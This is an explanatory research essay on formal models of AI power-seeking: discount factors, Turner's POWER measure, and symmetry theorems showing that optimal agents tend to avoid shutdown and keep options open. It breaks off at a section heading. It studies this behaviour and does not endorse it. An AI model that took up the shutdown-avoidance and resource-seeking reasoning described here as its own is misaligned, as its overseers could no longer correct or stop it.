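# How time horizon and environment structure affect power-seeking in formal models and experiments

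## The claim and the definitions it depends on

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Power-seeking is behavior that gains or keeps the means of achieving goals, whatever those goals are. For example, an agent seeks power if it blocks its own shutdown or collects far more computing resources than it currently needs. Researchers study power-seeking mainly because almost any goal might produce it.

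Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave this idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes much the same aims as "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. It has a reason to acquire money, which would buy chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

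Bostrom lists self-preservation, protection of final goals from change, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. Omohundro's groups are self-protection (which includes protecting goals), resource acquisition, efficiency, and self-improvement. Other writers add keeping options open. Together, these give five convergent behaviors: self-preservation, resource acquisition, keeping options open, goal preservation, and self-improvement, which here includes efficiency and better technology.

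In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims within the thesis. The first is that certain things would be useful for many goals, and the second is that many agents would in fact pursue them. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most formal work narrows the gap between these claims by assuming that agents act optimally for a reward function that already includes everything they value, including any moral concerns.

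### When power-seeking should disappear

Convergent behaviors are a kind of investment, in which the agent gives up something now, if only effort, for a better position later. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future, and Omohundro's argument for efficiency starts from a one-time sacrifice that brings benefits over the system's whole lifetime. An investment makes sense only if the agent values later reward and its present choice affects what it can do later. This leads to the claim that power-seeking should fade as the agent discounts later reward more heavily, and should be absent where the agent's choice leaves its options unchanged.

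Both parts of the claim have informal precedents in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that short-term objectives leave an agent little time to gain and use power, which weakens the incentive to deceive or acquire resources when doing so would help only in the long run. He also discusses controlling the options a system has. For example, a computer without internet access rules out certain kinds of hacking. He doubts that short horizons fully solve the problem, because a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. How short the horizon must be depends on what the system can do within it.

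A footnote in Bostrom's paper describes an agent that discounts the future exponentially and could launch a probe a hundred million years from now to collect more resources. Seen from today, the probe's return is almost worthless, but the resources spent on the launch are discounted by the same factor, so the launch can still be worthwhile. Discounting therefore penalizes a long delay between an investment and its return, but does not by itself penalize investments made far in the future.

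The two conditions also bear on whether a single tendency or several separate drives explain the convergent behaviors. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many or all of them fall under power-seeking, although Omohundro and Bostrom give power little explicit role. Survival fits well because a destroyed agent has only one future available, while a surviving agent has several and could get roughly that same one by doing nothing. Free information also fits because an agent can always ignore it and so loses no options by having it. Resources fit less neatly because the claim that money or energy helps with every end requires some idealization. Bostrom, by contrast, gives each behavior its own argument and exceptions. For example, a software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body but still have reason to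 protect its goals, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence.

If one tendency drives all five behaviors, shortening the horizon or removing the stakes should weaken them together. Separate drives would also weaken together if each depended on future payoffs, so this result would give only modest support to a single source. It would be stronger evidence against a single source if some behaviors weakened and others persisted. For example, if an agent with a one-step horizon still avoids shutdown when survival brings no immediate reward, concern for future options cannot explain it. A habit from training or a final value placed on survival would be a better explanation.

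### Markov decision processes and the discount factor

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides most of the mathematics used to state the claim. It uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every pair of state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is the screen and the actions are the moves.

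A reward function assigns a number to each state and stands in for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. If a policy leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward loses weight with each step of delay. An optimal policy makes this value as large as possible from every state. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, in the wording of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and one with γ near 1 gives future reward nearly full weight. At γ = 1 the sum can grow without limit, so researchers turn to the long-run average reward per step, and a policy that maximizes it is average-optimal.

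The time horizon is how far ahead reward still matters, roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. *POMRL* (2022) uses this quantity as the effective planning horizon. It equals the sum of all the weights on reward, 1 + γ + γ² + …. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps, but about 35 percent of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share of the weight. In the last column below, that share is 1 percent.

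| γ | Time horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Steps that contain 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 459 |

Papers use "discount rate" in opposite senses. Turner and colleagues use it for γ, so a high rate means a patient agent. When Bostrom writes of an agent with a "very high discount rate", he means an impatient one, with γ near 0.

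In a comment on his follow-up essay *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner distinguishes two kinds of short-sighted agent, one that discounts later reward and one that can plan only a few steps ahead. The second may value the distant future fully but be unable to compute how to act on it. Turner agrees that gaining power is a good heuristic for such an agent, so limited foresight may encourage the power-seeking that heavy discounting should weaken.

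Greater patience, meaning a higher discount factor γ, does not always push choices in the same direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two small environments in which the path forks. In one, the optimal agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. In the other, it goes left for very small γ, right for intermediate values, and left again for very large ones. With one fixed reward function, the effect of γ therefore depends on where the rewards lie. To isolate the environment's contribution, one has to look across many reward functions.

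### POWER

The simplest way to generate many reward functions is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This is called IID (independent and identically distributed) reward. Every state has the same chance of a high reward, so any systematic difference between two actions must come from the layout of the environment. Under the uniform distribution, the expected reward of the best available state is 1/2 with one state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, and each further state raises it by a smaller amount.

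POWER, written in capitals to mark it off from the everyday word, extends this to whole environments. For a state s and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, which is the discounted reward that an agent starting at s collects if it acts optimally for the reward function R. E is the average over all the reward functions in the distribution. The agent knows its reward function before it plans and picks the best policy for that function, and the formula then averages the results. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from s across many possible goals, using the best policy for each.

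Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The agent is already in that state, so the reward does not reflect its control over the future.

The factor (1−γ)/γ corrects for the length of the horizon. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Without a correction, a patient agent would seem to have much more power merely because it adds up more reward. Dividing by the total weight turns the discounted sum of rewards into a weighted average per step, on the same scale as the rewards. For a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, under uniform IID reward, the expected future reward is 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99, but POWER is 1/2 in both cases.

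Turner and colleagues compare that shutdown state with two small rooms. In the first room, the agent can move between two states and stay in either indefinitely. Its POWER is 2/3 at every γ, the expected maximum of two draws. The second room also has two states, but the agent must leave one of them after each visit. Measured from the state where it can remain, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon lowers POWER in this room because a short-sighted agent cares mostly about the next step, when both states are available, while a patient agent also cares about later steps, and it can occupy the second state only every other step.

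An action is POWER-seeking, relative to another, if it leads to states with higher expected POWER. The published definition uses "greater than or equal to", so if two actions lead to equal expected POWER, each counts as POWER-seeking relative to the other, whereas neither would under a strict inequality.

### Optimality probability

POWER measures how well an agent can meet its goals from a given position, averaged across possible goals, so a large gain on a few goals can raise it. To measure how many goals favor an action, Turner and colleagues define the action's optimality probability as the share of reward functions, under a given distribution, for which some optimal policy takes it. An action that is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions has an optimality probability of 2/3, even if its advantage is tiny in each case.

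An action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner's essay gives the example of a person who can attend college, which opens two careers, or trade school, which opens a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers available. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the best one requires college two times out of three, and trade school is then an unnecessary detour. Turner and colleagues calculate such a case for a patient agent with uniform IID reward. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other, yet it is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, while the other is optimal for 2/3. The definitions therefore don't make power-seeking optimal, and a claim that it tends to be optimal needs an argument.

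Given this distinction, "fade" in the first part of the claim can only refer to the share of reward functions that favor entering the room with two free states over shutting down. The difference in POWER doesn't fade, because the room has POWER 2/3 and shutdown has 1/2 at every γ. As γ approaches 0, only the reward of the very next state matters, and with IID reward each next state is equally likely to be the better one, so the share that favors entering falls to 1/2.

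The second part depends on the options at stake, meaning the difference between the futures that two actions leave open. An agent may have thousands of options but none at stake if both of its available actions lead to the same state. The actions then have equal POWER, and a longer horizon gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

### What each kind of evidence can test

In a problem with a few states, researchers can vary γ and the options at stake separately and calculate exact answers by hand, though the answers hold only for that problem. Theorems cover whole classes of environments, such as those in which a symmetry relates the futures of one action to those of another. Most of these theorems concern optimal policies, and Thorstad objects that counting over rearranged reward functions reveals little about how any particular agent will behave. In gridworlds (mazes of square cells)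 small enough for a computer to calculate the POWER of every cell, researchers can see how POWER changes with γ in layouts too irregular for the theorems.

Experiments with trained agents drop the assumption of optimality. Researchers can train myopic agents, which give no weight to reward beyond a short horizon, and check whether the learned behavior matches the theory. They can also observe self-preservation directly through shutdown tests in gridworlds and language-model agents, but a language model in use has no discount factor γ that an experimenter can set, so its horizon must be inferred. Shutdown tests alone can't show whether an agent has one tendency or several drives. To distinguish these, researchers need to measure at least two convergent behaviors in the same agent as its horizon or stakes change.

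## A small decision problem with both controls

A problem with one decision and three possible endings is enough to vary the horizon and the stakes separately. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), Alex Turner and Logan Riggs describe an agent that can either eat candy or wait. If it eats the candy, it stays in the candy state forever. If it waits, it spends one step in a waiting state, then chooses to eat chocolate or hug a friend and stays with that choice forever. Candy, chocolate and hug are end states, meaning the agent can remain in them. The waiting state has its own reward, which the agent collects once.

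The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to rewards after the next step. The number of end states reachable from the waiting state determines how many options the agent gives up by taking the candy, because candy always leads to exactly one end state.

In a note added in 2023, Turner wrote that the essay's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The calculations below are also narrow and technical. They assume an agent that already acts optimally for its reward function and don't address whether training would produce one.

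### The probability that waiting is optimal

Let C be the reward of the candy state, W the reward of the waiting state, and M the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards. Reward is IID and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that takes the candy collects C at every later step, which adds up to C/(1−γ). An agent that waits collects W once and then M forever, which adds up to W + γM/(1−γ). Multiplying both sums by 1−γ puts them on the scale of a single reward without changing which is larger. Candy is then worth C, and waiting is worth

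X = (1−γ)W + γM.

X is a weighted average of two rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A uniform reward C has a 70 percent chance of being at most 0.7, a 40 percent chance of being at most 0.4, and so on. The chance that waiting is at least as good as candy is therefore X itself, once X is known. X varies with the reward function but is independent of C, so the overall probability is its average:

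P(waiting is optimal) = P(C ≤ X) = E[X] = (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The 2/3 is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. The probability that waiting is optimal rises linearly from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 2/3 at γ = 1, passing 0.58 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 the agent compares only C with W, and each is equally likely to be larger. As γ approaches 1, the reward from the single step in the waiting state becomes negligible, and the agent heads for the best of the three end states, two of which lie behind the wait. Candy is the best destination with probability (3−γ)/6, and chocolate and hug with probability (3+γ)/12 each.

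POWER at the start follows from the same two quantities. An optimal agent gets whichever of C and X is larger, so its POWER is the average of that maximum. For a fixed number x between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of x and a uniform draw is (1 + x²)/2. Averaging over X, and using E[X²] = 1/3 + γ²/6, gives

POWER(start, γ) = 1/2 + E[X²]/2 = 2/3 + γ²/12.

POWER rises from 2/3, the expected best of two next states, to 3/4, the expected best of three end states. It rises slowly at first because it depends on the square of γ. At γ = 0.1, the share of reward functions that favor waiting is already 1.7 percentage points above one half, but POWER has grown by less than 0.001. At such a short horizon, the later steps change the agent's decision only when C and W are nearly equal, and the agent then gains very little by choosing correctly.

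### Why POWER can differ when the chances are equal

At every γ, the waiting state has POWER 2/3, the same as the room with two free states described earlier, and the candy state has POWER 1/2, the same as the shutdown state. Waiting is therefore the POWER-seeking action even in the limit γ = 0, where it is optimal for only half of reward functions.

The POWER of the waiting state reflects the choice between chocolate and hug, which is two steps away from the start. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies at γ = 0 maximize only the reward of the next state. The agent at the start therefore ignores the choice between chocolate and hug.

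POWER doesn't show this because its definition divides by the total weight on future steps, however small that weight is. We can recover the probability of waiting by putting the weight back. Waiting leads to a state with 1/6 more POWER than choosing candy does, and the agent at the start weights that difference by γ, so the average advantage of waiting is γ/6. With a uniform candy reward, the probability of waiting exceeds one half by the same amount. A strictly myopic agent therefore enters the higher-POWER state half the time, but only because that state has the higher immediate reward in those cases.

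### More options and longer delays

The argument extends to n end states that the agent reaches after passing through d intermediate states. The generalization is a new calculation and not a published result, though each step repeats one from the candy problem. The agent collects the rewards of the intermediate states on the way and then stays in the best of the n end states. On the scale of a single reward, the intermediate states together have weight 1−γ^d and the end state has weight γ^d. The average intermediate reward is 1/2, and the expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n+1). Therefore

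P(waiting is optimal) = (1−γ^d)/2 + γ^d · n/(n+1) = 1/2 + γ^d · (n−1)/(2(n+1)).

With n = 2 and d = 1, the formula again gives 1/2 + γ/6. Its second term, the excess over an even chance, is the product of two factors. The first, γ^d, is the weight the agent gives to everything from the end state onward. The second, (n−1)/(2(n+1)), depends only on the options available. If γ = 0 or n = 1, one factor is zero and so is the excess. Both parts of the claim therefore hold exactly for this family of problems.

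The table below gives the probability for ten end states, along with the limit that it approaches as the number of end states grows.

| γ | Intermediate states, d | Weight of the end state, γ^d | P(waiting) with n = 10 | Limit for very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.541 | 0.550 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.643 | 0.674 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.870 | 0.952 |

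The second and fourth rows are almost the same, although one agent's horizon is ten times the other's. The excess depends on the delay relative to the horizon. It halves with about every 7 steps of delay at γ = 0.9, and with about every 69 at γ = 0.99. An agent therefore needs no particular horizon to favor keeping its options open. A horizon of ten steps is enough if the options arrive within the next step or two.

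Extra options only partly make up for delay. At γ = 0.9, ten end states after ten intermediate states give a probability of 0.643, slightly less than the 0.650 from two end states after one intermediate state. Even a million end states after the longer delay would not raise the probability above 0.674, because extra options can at most make the final reward nearly certain to be close to 1, and the agent gives that reward only about a third of the total weight.

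For a very patient agent, the delay has almost no effect, and the probability of waiting depends almost entirely on the number of end states, n. It approaches n/(n+1), which is 10/11 for ten end states. Turner and Riggs get the same fraction in a small maze from a standard textbook, with eleven cells where the agent can remain. If one of those cells represents shutdown, a patient agent with IID reward goes there only when that cell has the highest reward, which has a 1 in 11 chance. They also count outcomes in part of a game of tic-tac-toe against a fixed opponent, where five of the agent's moves end the game immediately and a sixth keeps five other final positions available. The sixth move is optimal for half of reward functions, and each of the others is optimal for a tenth.

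### A fork where the horizon decides which path has more POWER

In the candy problem, waiting leads to the higher-POWER state at every γ, so a longer horizon only strengthens the preference for waiting. In other layouts, the horizon changes which state has more POWER. Turner and Riggs compare this to two roommates, one of whom picks today's ice cream shop while the other picks where they will live next year. The first roommate has more power over the near future, and the second has more over the distant future.

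The formal version is a fork. The upper path leads to a state from which the agent must pass through one more state before choosing among three end states. The lower path leads to a state from which it can choose between two end states at once. On the upper path, the next step has an average reward of 1/2 and weight 1−γ, while the best of three end states has an average reward of 3/4 and weight γ. The two POWER values are therefore

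upper path: (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4
lower path: 2/3.

The two paths have equal POWER at γ = 2/3, a horizon of three steps. The lower path has more POWER below that value, and the upper path has more above it. At γ = 0.5, the upper path has 0.625 and the lower path has 0.667. At γ = 0.9, the upper path has 0.725.

The path favored by most reward functions also changes with γ. If the agent must choose one of the two, the upper path is optimal for about 48 percent of reward functions at γ = 0.1. This share rises to 60 percent as γ approaches 1, because three of the five end states lie on that path. Shortening this agent's horizon enough therefore reverses its tendency to seek the larger set of options, leaving a slight tendency to seek the smaller set, which it can use sooner. An experimenter who measured only how often the agent took the upper path would conclude that power-seeking had disappeared,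 although the agent had switched to a nearer source of POWER.

Turner and Riggs add a third action, staying at the fork, which keeps both paths open. Staying gives a patient agent the most POWER, 6/7 in the limit, because the agent can now remain in any of six states, including the fork. But staying is optimal only when the fork has the highest reward of the six, which happens for 1/6 of reward functions. Otherwise, the agent does better by giving up its other options and going to the end state with the highest reward.

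### Which results need uniform reward

The line 1/2 + γ/6, its generalization to n and d, and the formula for POWER at the start all assume uniformly distributed reward. The line's endpoints hold for any IID reward distribution without ties. Waiting is optimal for half of reward functions at γ = 0 and for n/(n+1) of them as γ approaches 1, because in each case the rewards being compared are equally likely to be the highest.

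For γ between 0 and 1, the probability of waiting in the candy problem depends on the reward distribution. Suppose high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x. The probability of waiting is then 1/2 + γ/15 + γ²/10. At γ = 0.5 that is 0.558, compared with 0.583 for uniform reward.

The exact zero at n = 1 depends more on the reward distribution. With a single end state behind the wait, neither action keeps any options open, and both are equally likely to be optimal at every γ under uniform reward or any other IID distribution that is symmetric around its mean. Under the x² distribution, however, candy is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ(1−γ)/9, which peaks at 0.528 when γ = 0.5. This small preference comes from averaging rather than keeping options open. Candy's value comes from one draw, while the value of waiting is a weighted average of two, and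 when high rewards are common, a single draw beats that average slightly more than half the time. If low rewards are more common, the same effect favors waiting.

This effect can outweigh the extra option in the original problem, so which action is more likely to be optimal can depend on the reward distribution. Suppose each state has an even chance of a reward within 0.0001 of 1, and otherwise has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. At γ = 0.01, candy is optimal for about 53 percent of reward functions. When candy and the waiting state are both nearly perfect, waiting can gain the agent almost nothing, but the agent loses reward if chocolate and hug both turn out badly. The reversal is small and needs an unusual distribution and a very short horizon, but it shows that two later options don't always beat one immediate option under IID reward.

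The comparisons of POWER hold for any IID reward distribution in which rewards vary. The waiting state has more POWER than candy because the expected best of two rewards is higher than the expected value of one. The comparison at the fork reverses at some γ between 1/2 and 1, because a third option raises the expected maximum, but by less than the second did. For the x² distribution, it reverses at γ = 0.7.

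Giving both actions the same delay and the same number of end states also removes the stakes, and this works for every IID distribution. If each action leads to ten end states, the agent has twenty possible endings, but neither action is more likely to be optimal at any γ. This is because swapping the rewards of the two branches turns every case that favors one action into an equally likely case that favors the other. The general theorems about environment symmetry use swaps of this kind.

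## Theorems about environment symmetry

When one branch is larger than another, swapping their rewards also shows that the larger branch is optimal at least as often as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues built general theorems on this idea in the 2021 version of their paper. Their 2020 theorems assumed IID reward, but the later ones cover every reward distribution and even a single fixed reward function.

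### Orbits and the exact meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by permuting its rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. A ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

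The theorems compare two quantities that depend on the rewards, such as the POWER of two states or the optimality probabilities of two actions. Call them f and g. Then f is at least g for "most" reward functions if every orbit satisfies

number of members with f > g ≥ number of members with f < g.

Ties count for neither side. The condition is weak in that an even split or an orbit of only ties satisfies it, but it must hold for every orbit. Whatever set of reward values a designer starts with, the arrangements that favor g can't outnumber those that favor f.

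A reward distribution also has an orbit, which contains every version of the distribution with the states relabeled. Relabeling the states doesn't change an IID distribution, so its orbit has only one member, and "most" means that f is at least g for that distribution.

### The swapping argument

The candy problem needs one change to illustrate the proof. Suppose the candy comes in a wrapper, so the agent spends one step in an unwrapping state before reaching the candy. Unwrapping then leads to one end state, candy, while waiting leads to a choice of two, chocolate or hug, with the same delay.

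Turner and colleagues describe each possible future by the discounted time the agent spends in each state. In the candy future, the agent spends γ in the unwrapping state and γ²/(1−γ) in the candy state. The value of that future is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its state's reward, plus the reward at the start, which is the same for both actions.

Suppose we swap the labels of unwrapping and waiting, and those of candy and chocolate. The candy future becomes the chocolate future, with the same amount of time in each corresponding position. The futures available after waiting therefore contain a relabeled copy of those available after unwrapping. The relabeling must be an involution, meaning that it swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, so doing it twice restores the original labels.

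Take any reward function R that makes unwrapping strictly better than waiting, and swap its rewards in the same way to get R′. The chocolate future is now worth what the candy future was worth before, and vice versa. Therefore

waiting under R′ ≥ chocolate under R′ = candy under R > chocolate under R = candy under R′.

Under R′, waiting is strictly better. Repeating the swap recovers R, so no two reward functions share the same partner. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that make waiting strictly better as ones that make unwrapping strictly better, and waiting is at least as good as unwrapping for at least half of every orbit.

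The argument doesn't work in reverse because waiting also makes the hug available. Suppose candy is worth 0, chocolate 9, the hug 10, and every other state 0. Waiting is better, and it is still better if we swap the rewards for candy and chocolate, because the hug is still worth 10.

### Results that hold at every discount factor

Proposition 6.6 applies this argument to states. If the futures from one state contain a relabeled copy of the futures from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. The copy needs to include only futures that are uniquely best for some reward function and some γ. For example, it can leave out a future in which the agent alternates between two states if the agent could stay in either one, because staying in the better one is at least as good.

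Proposition 6.9 applies the argument to actions. If the futures after one action contain a copy of those after another, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal, again at every γ. The optimality result also requires that the agent can reach the states that follow these two actions only through those actions. Otherwise, swapping the states' rewards could change the value of a third action. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would therefore tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it only removes options.

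These propositions give the direction of a tendency but not its size. In the wrapped-candy problem with uniform IID reward, waiting can be calculated to be optimal for 50 percent of reward functions at γ = 0, about 62 percent at γ = 0.5, and 67 percent as γ approaches 1. Proposition 6.9 holds at γ = 0 only because it counts an even split as "most", so it is consistent with a tendency that disappears in a strictly myopic agent.

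The futures have to match step by step, which is a demanding condition. The original candy problem doesn't meet it, because the agent reaches the candy one step before it could reach the chocolate. In that problem, an unusual IID distribution made candy the more likely choice at a very short horizon. An IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, so this one counterexample rules out any result there for "most" distributions at every γ.

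The same mismatch matters for shutdown. In the main example used by Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down immediately or spend one step entering a room where it can choose a place to stay. Thorstad writes that the theorem favors the room over shutdown at any γ below 1. But the agent can't remain in the entrance of the room, so no future from there matches immediate, permanent shutdown. Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't apply, so the case for avoiding shutdown in this example rests on the results without discounting.

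### Results for agents that do not discount

An average-optimal agent evaluates only its long-run outcome, meaning the share of time it spends in each state over an endless run. That share is 100 percent for an end state the agent settles in, and 50 percent each for two states it alternates between. Anything that happens only a finite number of times, including the steps taken to reach the outcome, has no effect, so two actions can be compared even if one involves a much longer delay.

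By Proposition 6.12, if the long-run outcomes of state A contain a relabeled copy of those of state B, then at γ = 1, A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions. Theorem 6.13 is the corresponding result for optimal behavior. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another, and the remaining outcomes involve none of the same states, then average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

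Corollary 6.14 requires only two end states. Whenever staying in the first is strictly best, swapping the two states' rewards makes staying in the second strictly best. So for any given end state, it is average-optimal under most reward functions to end up somewhere else. If there is a third end state, the tendency is strict, meaning that the reverse comparison fails.

This result is about where agents end up, not which states they pass through. A robot might stop briefly in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, even if few reward functions would make it stay there. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one whose reward function favors ending up elsewhere has to avoid entering it.

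Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to a position in Pac-Man where a ghost is just to the player's left. Moving left kills the player and leads to a "game over" state that shows the final arrangement of the maze. Moving in other directions gives access to thousands of other long-run outcomes, so not moving left is average-optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of these functions resemble the game's real score. Many of the other outcomes may also be "game over" states with different final arrangements of the maze, so the result predicts only that the player avoids this immediate death, not that it tries to live forever.

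Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. How close γ must be, and so how patient the agent must be, depends on the environment and the reward distribution. At the fork described earlier, under uniform IID reward, any γ above 2/3 was enough. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding question about optimality probability to future work.

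### How the tendency grows with the number of options

A single swap guarantees half of each orbit, even if the larger set is a thousand times the size of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether many swaps would guarantee more, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. If the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n+1) of every orbit favors the larger set or is tied.

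The three Pac-Man endings show why. If an arrangement of rewards makes death best, swapping death's reward with the cherry's or the apple's produces two different arrangements that favor survival. No other arrangement that favors death produces either of these, so survival is favored at least twice as often. When the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, each arrangement that favors the smaller set can be turned into n arrangements that favor the larger one. The copies must be separate enough that swapping with one leaves the others unchanged.

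In the rooms example, the agent has three possible end states besides shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. The same fraction, n/(n+1) with n = 3, appeared earlier for patient agents with IID reward. The theorem extends it to any collection of reward values, however uneven, as long as ties count in favor of the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

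Turner states the result informally as a scaling law in a 2021 essay, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. The bound depends on the ratio between the sizes of the two sets, so one shutdown state against ten other end states gives the same bound as two against twenty. The theorem counts only whole copies, so two shutdown states against 51 other end states give 25 copies and a bound of 25/26. A conjectured refinement would raise this to 51/53, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. The improvement is larger for small sets. For two outcomes against three, the bound would rise from 1/2 to 3/5.

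A short horizon weakens this guarantee. In the wrapped-candy problem, waiting leads to two end states, but at γ = 0.5 it was optimal for only 62 percent of reward functions, less than the 2/3 that two separate copies would guarantee. The copies overlap at that γ because the chocolate and hug futures both pass through the waiting state. Futures overlap in this way whenever an action leads to a single next state, and the overlap is irrelevant only if the agent ignores temporary reward. Adding options therefore raises the guaranteed share for a patient agent, but for a discounting agent choosing between two such actions, the guarantee stays at one half.

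### Having few options and having none at stake

All of these results compare one set of futures with another, so the total number of options doesn't matter by itself. The candy problem has only three end states and still produces a tendency. In an environment with 100 states, where the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in one step, every state has POWER 100/101 at every γ under uniform IID reward. This is the highest possible value for 100 states, but the agent has no way to gain or lose POWER. It still goes to the state with the highest reward, but no state is a better position than another for goals in general.

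For example, consider a traveler who can fly to hundreds of cities, but only from the local airport. Going to the airport keeps those cities available, so it is useful for most travel plans. If the traveler instead has a private jet and a runway at home, the same cities are available without the trip. The reason to go to the airport disappears because going there no longer affects which cities the traveler can reach.

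Greater patience can also reduce the difference in POWER between states. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The difference can be as large as 0.5 at γ = 0.5, but it is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, because a patient agent can spend a step going back with little effect on its long-run reward. The large tendencies of patient agents come from choices they can't reverse, such as shutdown.

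### Repeated choices

The theorems cover one choice at a time, and a tendency that holds at each choice may not hold for the whole sequence. Suppose a patient agent with IID reward faces ten forks in a row. At each fork it can leave for an end state or continue, and after the last fork it chooses between two final end states. If every exit leads to a different end state, there are twelve in total. Continuing at the first fork is optimal for 11/12 of reward functions. But continuing at all ten forks is optimal only if one of the last two end states is the best, which is true for 1/6 of reward functions. For the other 5/6, the agent leaves at one of the forks, giving up its remaining options to reach the best end state.

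If all ten exits lead to the same shutdown state, there are only three end states. The agent then avoids shutdown at every fork for 2/3 of reward functions, and the fraction would be the same with a hundred forks. A patient agent loses nothing by continuing before the last fork, because it can still shut down later. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a more general result. If shutdown is strictly worse than some available alternative for 99.99 percent of an orbit, an average-optimal agent with any of those reward functions avoids shutdown in every situation where it can still reach that alternative. The tendency to avoid shutdown can therefore last, even though the tendency to keep options open is often temporary.

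### Irregular randomness

Randomness can break the symmetry that Theorem 6.13 requires. Suppose one action always leads to end state A, while the other has a 90 percent chance of leading to a choice between end states B and C, and otherwise leads to end state D. The theorem doesn't apply because no relabeling of states turns a certain outcome into a 90 percent chance. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the theorem's conditions hard to meet. The conditions are easier to meet in Pac-Man, because the ghosts mostly move according to fixed rules.

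In his essay, Turner expects the theorems to hold approximately in environments that are almost symmetric. They do in this example under uniform IID reward, where the riskier action is average-optimal for 65 percent of reward functions, compared with 67 percent without the chance of ending up in D.

But a new calculation shows that the guarantee can fail for some orbits. The example has six states, including the start and the state where the agent chooses between B and C. Penalties of 0, 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million can be assigned to these states in 720 ways, of which 420 favor A and only 300 favor the action with more options. The penalties are so far apart that a 10 percent chance of a larger one is worse than the certainty of a smaller one. The action with more options is therefore better only if D and at least one of B and C have smaller penalties than A. A small amount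 of irregular randomness leaves the average tendency almost unchanged, but the tendency is no longer guaranteed for every set of reward values.

### Rewards based on features

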